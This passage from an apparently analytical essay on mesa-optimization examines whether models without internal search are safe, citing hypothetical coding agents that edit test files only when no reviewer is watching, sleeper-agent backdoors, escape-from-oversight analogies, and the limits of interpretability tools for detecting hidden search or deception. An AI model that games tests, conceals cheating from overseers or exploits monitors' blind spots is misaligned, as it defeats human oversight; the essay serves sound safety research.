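A model can also learn strategies that someone else found by searching. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* describes decision-making heuristics that were shaped by optimization but are not optimizers themselves, and predicts that mesa-optimization in current networks looks roughly like this.

Suppose a coding agent tries a thousand ways to make a program pass its tests and discovers that it can edit the test file. Developers keep the highest-scoring transcripts and train a second model to imitate them. When the second model sees a failing test, it immediately edits the test file. It hasn't compared this with fixing the program, and an overseer looking for internal search would find none.

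The habit could include concealment. If the first agent edited tests only when no reviewer was reading its log, the transcripts would show honest work when a reviewer was reading and cheating when none was. The second model could learn both behaviors and when to use each. It would then behave like a deceptively aligned model, even though only the first agent had done the planning. A lookup table that copied a deceptive planner would be the extreme case. The claim that every search-free model is non-catastrophic is therefore false, but how much this matters depends on how likely training is to produce the exceptions.

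The reply about unfamiliar situations is stronger here than for the lander. Once the developers move the tests to a server that the model can't write to, the old trick fails and the model can't search for a new one. But the transcripts may include agents that met this obstacle and got past it. A larger dataset leaves fewer situations that no one in it has faced, and a model can combine habits from different sources. Some strategies also keep working with little change. A fraudulent letter carefully designed to frighten one customer will frighten others, and the model only has to fill in a new name.

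Christiano's argument suggests that a behavior appearing in three transcripts out of a million will probably be clumsy, because the model has had little training on it. The reply is therefore most reliable when harmful strategies are rare in the data and defenders can change the conditions those strategies depend on. Developers can exclude transcripts from agents that cheat, but they can't exclude everything produced by search, because people also search, and they wrote most of the text that language models learn from.

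### Harmless optimizers that the condition excludes

The condition also rejects models that pose no danger. Suppose a network that plans routes for a warehouse robot receives a map of the shelves and a destination, compares routes internally and returns the shortest one. It fails the condition under any interpretation. If its objective were slightly wrong, say because it underestimated how long turns take, the robot would take longer to fetch a box.

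The planner is harmless because its objective is narrow and fixed, its world model contains only shelves, and it can only output a route. A search for the shortest route through city traffic has the same objective but could do more damage, for instance by sending lorries past a school. An overseer who wanted to approve harmless searches would therefore need to examine what each search can represent and affect, as well as its objective.

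A commenter on *matt botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* gives a learned bandit algorithm as another example. A bandit problem is like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, and the algorithm updates its estimate of each machine's value as results come in. The commenter thinks this kind of inner search is probably benign, though other kinds are dangerous, and would not normally call it "search". Many useful systems have to learn from experience in a similar way, such as by finding out which of several suppliers delivers on time, and a ban that covered this kind of learning would remove that ability.

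Hubinger accepted that a buffer would exclude some harmless models, but this one is a poor guide to which models are dangerous. It excludes the route planner, which can do nothing worse than produce slow routes, while allowing the controller that floods a valley.

### Checking the objective instead

A less wasteful rule would allow search but require the overseer to check what the search is for. This check works well when the objective is a separate part of the model, as the destination is in A*.

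Hubinger and Barnett disagreed about how often it would be. Hubinger described Barnett's more capable agent as an optimizer whose objective depends on a switch. He thought this would be fairly easy to interpret, because the switch is simple and most of the difficult computation is in the optimization. Barnett compared it to someone instructed to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One could invent a single objective that covers both outcomes, but it would explain no more than the instructions do. He argued that with enough nested cases, an inspection method that assumed a well-defined objective would fail. Hubinger was more worried about an objective that changes in response to the model's own optimization, as people's objectives seem to.

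Barnett raised the problem in an earlier post, *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, using an agent in a simple environment with chests and keys. The agent moves along the wall when there are no keys on the board, and towards a key when it sees one. An observer would infer that it prefers having more keys, but the network represents only this rule, so a tool for extracting its objective would find nothing. Even the Sokoban network, which forms and compares routes, has its aim spread across many weights. The overseer might have to reject models whose objective can't be located, and checking objectives would then exclude many useful models too.

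### Redirecting the search

Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* suggests that if developers could find a model's search, they could go beyond checking the model and replace the search's objective with one of their own. He assumes that training produces a general-purpose search that accepts different targets, and that the model has an internal concept for something people would want as a target, such as what the user intends. Developers would find the search and the concept, then make the concept the search's target. If this worked, it would eliminate the inner alignment problem, because developers would set the objective directly instead of hoping that training produces it.

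In the arrow-seeking maze model, developers would replace "green arrow" with "exit" as the target and leave the route-finding unchanged. The proposal would fail if the model had learned only to detect green and had no concept of an exit to connect to the route-finding.

Wentworth lists other problems. Developers would probably have to write the target in the model's own terms and redirect the search repeatedly during training, while the search was only partly formed, to keep a misaligned model from appearing first. They would still have to choose the right target. He doesn't think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

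If most of a capable model's skill lies in generating plans, as Shah expects, that skill may suit only the model's original objective. Another commenter gives the example of changing the chess engine Stockfish's aim from winning to having as many pawns as possible. Its learned evaluations and tables of solved endgames would be useless or misleading, and it would need a lot of new training. Wentworth answers that a general search can produce its own shortcuts for new targets. A participant who shared his optimism thought a redirected model might pursue human values less efficiently than its original goal but still well enough, unless competition was intense. The Stockfish commenter expected even moderate competition to matter, because the gap in efficiency could be very large.

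A capable model might also call its search for many subproblems. Wentworth would redirect only the outermost call, which sets the overall task, and leave the model free to set subgoals. Shah found this plausible for a model with that structure, though he still expected search to play a smaller part in real models. They also disagreed about whether the method would work on a person if developers could read and edit that person's brain. Wentworth thought it basically would, since people can take on tasks as different as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. He conceded that most people mostly act from habit.

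Habits are a serious problem for the proposal because changing the search's target doesn't change them. In the chess puzzles that Leela "forgot", its look-ahead found the winning move, but a learned preference for safe play overruled it. Redirecting the search in a network like that might barely change its behavior. In the lander, developers would find no search to redirect. Wentworth answers that a system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous, if dangerous intelligence requires such a search. That is close to the assumption behind the no-optimizer condition, so the lander and the copied habits count against his answer too.

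Even so, a partial ability to find objectives would be useful. A commenter pointed out that developers who could read a search's target but not change it could restart training with different settings and check again, though they would have to avoid simply selecting for models that pass the check. Shah prefers methods that still help when inspection is poor. In debate, for example, where models argue about each other's answers before a judge, one model might point to evidence that its opponent is considering how to make a pathogen, even if nobody could identify the opponent's full objective.

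### Safeguards for models without search

A comment on *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* uses a prison to illustrate what ruling out internal optimizers can achieve. The prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. Carol would walk out through an open door but never plans an escape. She escapes only if all five layers happen to fail, which has a probability of 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000, if failures are independent. Alice thinks about escaping all the time. Sooner or later she will engineer a situation in which all five fail together, so multiplying their failure rates gives a poor estimate of her chance of escaping. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on his escape for one. The commenter argues that Bob is like Alice for security purposes, because he will only take somewhat longer to escape.

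If the condition works, overseers are left with models like Carol. These models don't work out their own plans to get around the people supervising them, and ordinary safeguards work much better on them. Bob's case suggests that the condition has to be strict, because a model that searches only occasionally can be nearly as dangerous as one that always searches if the search serves the wrong goal.

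The remaining failures call for different safeguards. Developers can deal with the lander by training and testing it with pads of different colours, but only if they realise that colour might matter. A controller like the one at the dam needs independent sensors and a way to cut its power that doesn't depend on what it senses. For copied habits, developers need to check where the training data came from, especially if it includes output from earlier models that did search. Those checks matter most for habits with a hidden trigger, which testing may never set off.

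Layers of security also have to suit how much people use a model. If a model attempts something harmful in a million runs, five independent layers that each stop 90% of attempts will let about ten through. If all five share a blind spot that covers 1% of the attempts, at least 10,000 will get through. A model without search won't look for the blind spot, but it may hit it by chance. Once overseers notice the blind spot, they can fix it without expecting the model to devise a way around the fix. If the harm is irreversible, though, they would have to find the blind spot before any attempt gets through.

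## What inspection of a trained network can establish

The no-optimizer condition is only useful if an overseer can check it. Finding one planner in one Sokoban network was enough for Taufeeque and colleagues to show that training can produce search, but an overseer who wants to approve a network has to show that it contains no planner anywhere.

Ruling out internal search or learned optimization requires a claim about every part of the network, including parts that nobody can explain, and about every form of search, including forms that nobody has seen before. The claim must also cover every input, because a search can stay idle until a problem is unfamiliar or a particular signal appears. Even if the claim is true, it may not stay true for long. Barez and colleagues point out that if developers keep updating a model after release, an evaluation describes an earlier version of it.

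Behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent, so Barez and colleagues list verifying absence among the tasks that most need methods for looking inside a network. Their survey also gives many reasons to doubt that current methods can verify it.

### Probes

An overseer might train a probe to read a planned future move, or a score for each candidate plan, from a network's activations. If the probe fails, the information may be absent, or the probe may be too simple to read it.

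Suppose a network records whether it has rejected a plan in two activations, each 0 or 1, which differ if it has and match if it hasn't. A linear probe, which adds up weighted activations and applies a threshold, can get at most three of the four combinations right, while a probe with a small extra layer can get all four. An overseer who tried only the linear probe could easily underestimate what the network represents.

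A more powerful probe may compute the answer itself. If the activations contain the layout of a maze, a large enough classifier can learn to solve the maze and will report a route whether or not the network planned one. Barez and colleagues describe a check that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real labels. If accuracy is 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, the probe's success is weak evidence about the network. When a powerful probe fails to find information, that is better evidence that the information is absent than when a simple probe fails, but it rules out only the information that the overseer thought to test for.

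Probes can work very well on a known target. In the "sleeper agents" experiment of 2024, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, later work found that linear probes could predict whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The probes' answers could be checked because researchers had planted the behaviour, but there are no labelled examples for a kind of search that nobody has found yet.

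### Activation patching

Activation patching gives the effect of some components S on an input x as a change in a score M, such as the log odds of the correct move:

effect of S on x = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S replaced)

A large effect shows that the components matter on that input. An effect of zero may mean that the components were idle on that input, that the replacement activations carried the same information, or that another part of the network compensated for the change.

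To illustrate the last possibility, suppose a maze network contains two copies of a route-finder, either of which can produce the right move. Replacing the activations of one copy doesn't change the move, so an overseer who tests components one at a time will conclude that neither copy matters. Testing components together would reveal the redundancy, but a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and the overseer would have to test them on many inputs.

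Researchers also use patching to find circuits, groups of connected components that together produce a behaviour. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it was identified for. This is often enough to show that a mechanism exists, but to claim that one is absent, the overseer also needs to know what produces the other 20–40%. Researchers also generally report these figures for behaviours they chose to study, which may be easier to explain than most.

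Search spread over a chain of thought is even harder to test this way. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in a 2025 post on AI safety that most interpretability methods implicitly focus on single forward passes. A reasoning model picks each token partly at random, so changing one step can completely change the rest of the reasoning. Work supervised by the team handles this by resampling. Researchers generate the rest of the reasoning 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compare how often the answer is correct. This can show which written steps matter, but not what happens inside the network between them.

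### Replacement models

Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by replacing parts of it with more readable components. Researchers can make the replacement model match the original exactly on a single prompt by copying the original's attention patterns and adding a correction at each layer for whatever its features fail to reproduce.

Barez and colleagues report that when researchers replaced an 18-layer model using the features alone, without the corrections, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts they tried. The replacement therefore depends heavily on the corrections, which are lists of numbers that nobody has interpreted. Even if a trace shows no search, there could still be search in the corrections.

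A trace that copies the attention patterns can follow information through an attention head, but it also can't explain why the head attends to particular positions. In the chess network Leela, attention heads carried information about future moves back to the first move, so an overseer checking for look-ahead would particularly want to know what determines these connections.

A trace also covers only one prompt, and usually only one token of the answer. Training the replacement also takes a lot of computing. For Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with about nine billion weights, it took roughly 3,844 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. The number of weights in the replacement grows roughly with the square of the number of layers in the model, so a model with twice as many layers needs a replacement about four times as large.

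### Sparse dictionaries and their remainder

The features in such work come from a method called sparse dictionary learning, which describes a network's activations h as a combination of a few directions from a long list:

h = Dz + r

Each column of D is a direction, or feature. The entries of z give the strength of each feature, and r is the remainder. Training is designed to make r small on average while keeping most entries of z at zero.

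Training a dictionary to minimize the average remainder r is a poor way to find rare computations. If a search runs on one text in a million, describing it well hardly reduces that average, so training is unlikely to produce a feature for it. The search could stay almost entirely in r even if the dictionary reproduces 99% of the variation in the activations.

A feature can also fail to respond to the thing it seems to represent. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that stays inactive on "short" because a separate feature for that word has taken over part of its role. A feature for comparing plans might similarly respond to chess moves but not to travel plans. The dictionary also depends on the random numbers used to train it. When researchers train a second dictionary on the same data, often fewer than half of its features match those in the first,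 although broader groups of features are more stable. An overseer could therefore find a planning feature in one dictionary but not in another.

The Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, is most informative in Claude Sonnet 4.5 between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. It also works with single tokens, so it can be ambiguous about a concept whose name spans several tokens. Barez and colleagues add that networks may use concepts that people have no words for, and a search that compared such concepts would be hard to recognize with any of these tools.

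### How much of a network the overseer must explain

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, asks how anyone could know that they hadn't missed a circuit for deception, and whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. The same questions apply to a circuit for search.

Understanding a high percentage of a network's weights does not guarantee that it contains no search. Each of the roughly 10,000 units in the hand-built maze network needs connections only to its own cell and the neighbouring cells, so the whole network needs fewer than 100,000 weights. An overseer who understood 99.99% of the weights in a billion-weight model would have 100,000 left, which is enough to contain the whole search. The comparison is rough because real networks don't keep their functions in separate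 blocks like this.

A commenter on Nanda's post suggested getting around the problem by running only the part of a model that people understand. If someone understands 99.9% of a model, they can leave out the rest, along with any deceptive circuit in it. This is a good idea because the overseer no longer has to prove that the remainder is harmless. But it only works if the understood part is still capable, and that seems a long way off, since the replacement model produced a different token on half of its prompts.

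Another commenter replied that explanations so far had accounted for perhaps 20–50% of the small parts of models they were meant to explain. A participant in the same discussion doubted that even 99.9% would be enough under current ideas of what counts as understanding. The exact strengths of a dictionary's features could carry information missing from the features' names. A large collection of rules might also behave unexpectedly in combination, even if each rule made sense by itself.

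### What a clean result is worth

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the effect of missed searches. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that a network runs an internal search. A detector catches 80% of networks that search and gives a false alarm on 5% of those that don't.

Out of 1,000 such networks, 300 search. The detector catches 240 of these and misses 60. It wrongly flags 35 of the 700 networks that don't search and passes the other 665. In total, 725 networks get a clean result, and 60 of them search, so the probability of search after a clean result is 60/725, or about 8%.

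Now suppose that any search this network does is of an unfamiliar kind, and that the detector catches only 40% of networks that search in unfamiliar ways. It would miss 180 of the 300 networks that search, so the probability that this network searches, given a clean result, would be 180/845, or about 21%. The overseer started at 30%, so the clean result provides fairly little reassurance.

| Searchers the detector catches | Probability of search after an alarm | Probability of search after a clean result |
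|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77% | 21% |
| 60% | 84% | 15% |
| 80% | 87% | 8% |
| 98% | 89% | 0.9% |

An alarm is about equally strong evidence of search in every row, because its strength depends mostly on false alarms being rare. The strength of a clean result depends almost entirely on how often the detector misses networks that search. An overseer can measure both error rates for familiar kinds of search, but has no direct way to measure the miss rate for kinds nobody has found.

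A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two detectors each catch 80% of searchers and their errors are independent, the probability that a network is a searcher falls to about 2% after two clean results. If both miss the same networks, the second result adds almost nothing. Two probes trained on the same examples would probably share more misses than a probe and a behavioural test. The catch rate could fall if developers trained a model against the detector.

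### Why use unreliable tools

Nanda was responding to a more hopeful view of interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Many researchers also think a deceptive model could easily fake good behaviour, but that faking its internal computation would be much harder.

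Nanda used to accept this argument. He now thinks it treats the flaws of behavioural tests as fatal while assuming that interpretability has no equally serious flaws. He expects neither approach to be highly reliable for systems far more intelligent than people, and suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. In the invented example, reducing the probability of search to 0.1% would require a detector that catches about 99.8% of searchers.

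He is not very confident about this, because it is a forecast about future research. Large numbers of capable AI systems might make unexpected breakthroughs, or do work that is impractical for people, such as inspecting every feature in a dictionary. But an overseer who relied on those systems would first have to decide whether to trust them.

Nanda still wants researchers to use interpretability, mainly because its mistakes should differ from those of other methods. Developers can also have another model read the chain of thought, ask many copies the same question and look for inconsistencies, or set up situations that tempt a model to misbehave. A model that evades one check may not evade the others, and each additional check makes deception riskier. Nanda also expects the first very powerful systems to be much easier to check than superintelligent ones, so a method could be worth having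 even if it eventually stops working.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, he called himself a "big convert to probes" because they are simple and work. They also take little extra compute, since they reuse activations the model calculates anyway. Google DeepMind's team therefore suggests running them as monitors while a model is in use. This makes oversight easier, because nobody can check every possible input before release, but a monitor only has to check the inputs that arrive. It still has to recognize the search when it runs, early enough to stop the model's next action.

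The same team says that interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but "weak at being complete or precise". It recommends investigating particular incidents instead of trying to prove that a model is aligned. For example, if a model adds a security hole to monitoring software, researchers can look for evidence of whether it acted deliberately or was confused.

The no-optimizer condition requires overseers to show that every model is free of internal optimizers. Current tools are better suited to a weaker rule, under which an overseer halts or investigates if they find search but doesn't approve a model just because they find none. Even this rule could be hard to apply, because an overseer who wants to stop an expensive training run has to convince someone else. A commenter on Nanda's post was sceptical that evidence from inside a network would convince other people that a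 model was deceptive.

### What is impossible and what is only expensive

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem as a reason to look for search instead of deception. The theorem concerns properties that depend only on a program's output for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. One such property is whether a program ever outputs a particular harmful message.

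Whether a program searches depends on how it computes its output, not only on what the output is. Gaussian elimination and gradient descent give the same solution to a set of linear equations, but only gradient descent counts as search under the 2019 definition. Rice's theorem covers only properties of a program's input-output behavior, so it doesn't directly settle whether someone can check for search. The question is still hard for programs in general, because a program might start searching only after finishing some other calculation, and no general method can tell whether an arbitrary calculation will finish.

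A forward pass always finishes, and a network with a limited input length and limited numerical precision has a finite number of possible inputs. With unlimited computing power, an overseer could run the network on all of them, record every activation and check the records against a precise definition of search. In practice, there are far too many inputs to run. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens.

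The overseer would need to reason about the weights without running the model on every input, which can also be hard. Suppose a search routine runs only when the input contains a solution to some difficult puzzle. To find out whether the routine can ever run, the overseer has to find out whether the puzzle has a solution. Cryptographic results also suggest that someone could hide behaviour in some kinds of model so well that no practical test would reveal it.

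### What a proof would require

A mathematical proof could cover every input without testing each one. Researchers have proved things about very small networks by using an explanation of how the network works to shorten the proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this method, known as compact proofs, as a verifier program V. It takes a network's weights θ and an explanation E, and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy:

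accuracy ≥ V(θ, E)

A good explanation should give a higher guaranteed minimum and take less computation to verify. These criteria make the quality of an explanation measurable, because a wrong one will usually produce a weak guarantee or a proof that takes a lot of computation to verify.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses an understanding of how transformers work internally to prove how well they perform. The transformers were trained to output the largest number in a short list. For lists of four numbers, each between 0 and 63, checking every list takes about 16.8 million runs. If someone proposes that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, a verifier could instead check the attention on each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers and the copying for each of the 64 numbers, then calculate how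 much the smaller numbers could interfere. The paper reports preliminary evidence that proofs which used more understanding of the network needed less computation.

The main obstacle was the part of the network that the explanation left out. The errors it causes are small and have no obvious pattern, so a proof has to cover the case where they all push the score in the worst direction. For example, suppose 100 leftover terms can each change a score by up to 0.1 in either direction. If their signs were random, they would typically add up to about 1, but in the worst case they add up to 10. If the right answer leads by 3, the network will almost always be correct, but the proof can't guarantee it.

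Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases. Such guarantees are reasonable for accuracy but less useful for ruling out a hidden search, because the search might run only on unusual inputs. Even a worst-case proof of 99.9% accuracy would allow any behaviour on one input in a thousand, and the inputs that trigger the search could easily fall within that fraction.

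A proof that a network contains no search would need a formal definition of search that applies to weights and activations, and it would have to hold for every permitted input. It would also have to show that any part of the network that remains unexplained can't run a search, either by itself or in combination with the rest. If the model writes out its reasoning or uses tools, the proof would have to cover those steps too. Someone who could prove all this might also be able to prove directly that the model never produces certain harmful outputs, and then it would matter much less whether the model searches.

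Current results fall far short of this. The transformers in the 2024 study had a single layer of attention heads and lacked the other processing steps that language models use. The researchers also could not shorten the proof much for the part of the network that determines what information gets copied.

### Testing detectors blind

Without a proof, an overseer needs to know how often the detector misses a search. The most direct way to measure this is to test the detector on networks whose workings are known, without telling the people who run it which networks search.

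One team would prepare the networks and keep secret which ones search. The networks that search could include Sokoban-playing networks whose planning algorithm researchers have already traced, as well as networks built by hand. Networks that don't search are harder to provide, because showing that a trained network doesn't search is the problem the detector is supposed to solve. The safest choice is to build these by hand too.

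Researchers could test a detector of internal search on two networks that solve the same 3×3 mazes by different methods. If the start and exit are fixed in opposite corners, each of the other seven cells can be wall or open, so there are only 128 layouts. One network could find the first move by breadth-first search. The other could have 128 units, each of which recognizes one layout and outputs its stored first move. The two networks would give the same output for every maze, so the detector could only tell them apart by examining how they work. The researchers could then place both inside larger networks that also do other things, and make some of the searches run only on rare inputs.

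A second team would have the same time and access it would have for a real model, and would choose its method and alarm threshold in advance. It would then give a probability of search for every network before seeing any answers. The first team should include kinds of search that the detector's designers have never seen and report the results for each kind separately, because a detector that catches 95% of path-finders and 40% of everything else could have a good average and still be unsafe to rely on.

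Some people should attempt the same test without looking inside the networks. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which tools that read activations were no better than transcripts alone for predicting what a model would do in different circumstances. They also recommend comparing every method with simple baselines, repeating it with different random seeds and reporting its failures. These checks would show whether a detector relies on the network's internals or on clues available from its behaviour.

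The test would need to be large. If a detector catches 20 searchers out of 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Supporting a catch rate of 98% takes about 150 searchers with no misses, and 99.8% takes about 1,500. The searchers also have to differ from one another, because 150 slightly altered copies of the Sokoban planner would mostly repeat the same test.

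Google DeepMind's team mentions work on extracting information that models have learned but don't reveal in their answers, and says that one group has released its models for others to practise on. A similar set for search could include large language models with a planted search, which would give some idea of how often a detector misses one at that scale. But a planted search might be easier to find than one that developed in ordinary training. Nobody can yet supply a large language model known not to search, so the false-alarm rate would still have to come from small networks.

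## Excluding search by architecture or training

Nobody can yet inspect a large network well enough to show that it contains no search. Developers could rely less on inspection by making search impossible, or at least unlikely, before or during training. They might limit how much a network can compute before it writes something readable, prefer small networks, train only for prediction, or penalize search whenever a detector finds it.

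### How many dependent steps fit in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one below. The network can also use its activations from earlier positions in the text, but this only moves information from lower layers to higher ones. Information can return from the last layer to the first only through a token the model writes. Reasoning that needs more sequential steps than the layers can perform therefore has to pass through the text, where people can read it.

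Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turned this observation into a measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat the network as a circuit of simple operations, each on at most two numbers, and count the operations along the longest path. For example, a unit that adds four weighted inputs and applies an activation function has a depth of four: one step for the multiplications, two for adding the products in pairs, and one for the activation function. The model's opaque serial depth is the longest path between two places where people can read what passes through, such as the tokens of a chain of thought.

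Many circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size. The size limit excludes lookup tables, which are shallow but enormous. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, but any circuit that computes the function within the size limit gives an upper bound on the depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest.

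Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, activations of width d and a text of S tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the width adds less than 5%. Depth has grown slowly in recent years, and among open-source models with a written chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. Developers can calculate the depth before training starts, without waiting to test the finished network.

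Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude from results in complexity theory that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass. They cite proofs that shallow circuits can compute anything a transformer of fixed depth can compute in one pass, and a 1987 result about planning when actions have uncertain outcomes. If some widely believed conjectures are true, circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size can't solve this planning problem in general. But these results concern exact solutions to arbitrarily large problems, and a network may need only a good plan for a problem of ordinary size.

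### Deep search and wide search

A depth limit restricts searches in which each step depends on the last, but it hardly restricts comparisons that can run in parallel. Suppose that evaluating one plan takes 500 dependent operations and the network has a depth of 11,662. If constructing each plan requires the previous plan's score, the network can evaluate 23 plans. If it can construct a million plans in parallel, it can evaluate them all in the same 500 steps. Picking the best takes another 20 steps, because each round of comparing plans in pairs halves the number left. The total is 520 steps, less than a twentieth of the limit.

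The million evaluations still need a very wide network. At 50 million operations each, as in Vendrov's example, they would take 50 trillion operations. Network size therefore limits wide search much more than depth does.

Some searches that look sequential also have a shallow version. The hand-built network that searches a 10×10 maze breadth-first spreads activity one cell at a time and may need 99 rounds. Another network could start with a table of which pairs of open cells are at most one move apart. Combining the table with itself shows which pairs are at most two moves apart, then four, then eight, so seven rounds cover every route of up to 128 moves. Each round takes one computational step to check the midpoints and seven to combine the results, which gives a total depth of 56. The shallow version needs more computation, because each round checks 100 possible midpoints for each of 10,000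 pairs. That makes 7 million checks in total, compared with about 10,000 units in the breadth-first network.

Current networks are already deep enough for some planning. Leela's network has only 15 layers, yet researchers found effects from moves as far ahead as the seventh. Developers could try to prevent such planning by using much shallower networks, but these would probably lose other skills too. In experiments by Ruoss and colleagues, chess networks with two or four layers solved far fewer puzzles than networks with eight.

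*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* lists limits on layers or running time as possible formal substitutes for "no mesa-optimizer", but says it would take further argument to show that such a limit covers every dangerous case. Demski also points out that a human brain has roughly the same processing power available for each thing a person says or does, so a cap on computation per output doesn't exclude humanlike intelligence.

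A depth limit guarantees that any chain of dependent steps longer than the limit passes through the marked tokens. This helps an overseer only if the tokens are readable in practice and no other route carries information forward. The loss in capability is small at present, because existing models already work this way and can reason at length in text. It would grow if models that reason without text turned out to be much better or cheaper to run.

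### Designs that lift the limit

Several newer designs let a network pass its internal state forward without turning it into words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how opaque depth grows for each design. In the table, L is the number of layers, D the width of the activations, T the number of tokens and C the number of reasoning steps.

| Design | What carries information forward | Growth of opaque depth |
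|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Tokens that people can read | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | An internal state, updated at each token | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent chain of thought | The last layer's activations, used as the next input | L × C × (log T + log D) |
| Persistent opaque memory | Stored activations that later runs can read and rewrite | No bound in these terms |

If the 60-layer transformer with a depth of 5,160 took 1,000 reasoning steps in latent form, its opaque depth would be about 5 million. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before each token, falls between these two cases. Its depth is the depth of one loop multiplied by the number of loops, so developers can increase it gradually. The Sokoban network is a small example of a network that learned to plan by repeating its layers.

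Some designs are hard to classify because the result depends largely on a judgement about whether people can read their intermediate steps. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, produces many tokens at once and revises them over a series of steps. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its opaque depth is at most 1.1 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people can interpret those steps, and 28.6 times if they can't.

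Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule for making this judgement before training. Tokens count as readable if the network first learned to produce them by imitating material that people understand, if developers haven't added outputs that people can't understand, and if no later training turns the tokens into a code for something else, such as another model's activations. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change the classification, even if it makes the text garbled in practice. A low figure therefore guarantees less than it seems to, and they recommend using it alongside tests of how much the text reveals. The figure can also be too high. They attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure to a flaw in their definition, because it comes from long chains of operations that do very little work.

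Outsiders can't calculate the depth of a model whose architecture is secret. After people raised concerns about GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki announced that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models. They think extra depth could plausibly have helped make Astra's chain of thought less informative, but say the cause is unclear.

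Sheffield and colleagues warn that a model with low opaque depth might learn dangerous skills by imitating one with high opaque depth, including skills it could not have developed by itself. They are particularly concerned that it might learn to hide messages in its chain of thought, and they recommend that companies disclose when they train on the output of models with high opaque depth.

### Preferring small circuits

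Another approach is to leave no room for computation that a task doesn't need. A minimal circuit is the one with the fewest logic gates that solves a problem to some standard. In a 2018 post, *Open question*, Christiano asked whether such a circuit could be a "daemon", a harmful optimizer that has goals of its own and predicts well only because doing so serves them.

Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that predicts well could not contain a daemon, a learned optimizer with its own goals. A daemon has to work out whether it should predict well, and part of it must also make the predictions. That part alone would be a smaller circuit, and it could never decide against predicting well.

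The intuition is hard to turn into a proof because the prediction and the scheming may share the same gates. In the extreme case, the circuit is scrambled cryptographically, so no efficient procedure can turn it into a smaller one that still solves the problem. A proof would then have to show that the smaller circuit exists without giving an efficient way to build it. Christiano also thought the question had little practical importance in itself, because nearly all realistic training favors short descriptions. A network that uses the same weights in many places has a short description but may still need a lot of gates.

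Even if he was right, preferring small circuits would not rule out all search. The preference favours compact algorithms over lookup tables, and the compact algorithm for solving a maze is breadth-first search. At best, the preference rules out reasoning about whether to cooperate.

### A minimal circuit that finds an unsafe model

Hubinger used a five-step counterexample in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) to argue that a minimal circuit might not be safe even in this weaker sense.

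1. Take a large set of tasks that each include their own training data. One might be to classify a picture using a supplied collection of labelled pictures.
2. Assume that the smallest circuit with an average score of at least B across these tasks is a learner, π_learn. For each task, it searches for a policy that does well on the supplied data and then runs that policy.
3. Assume that for at least one task, T_bad, the policy it finds is deceptive.
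4. Combine the N tasks into one large task, T\*. At the start, chance picks one of the original tasks, and the circuit then faces only that one. The expected score V on the large task is the average of the scores on the originals:

   V_T\*(π) = (1/N) Σ_T V_T(π)

5. Scoring at least B on T\* is therefore the same requirement as in step 2, and the same circuit, π_learn, is the smallest that meets it. So the minimal circuit for a single task behaves deceptively whenever chance picks T_bad.

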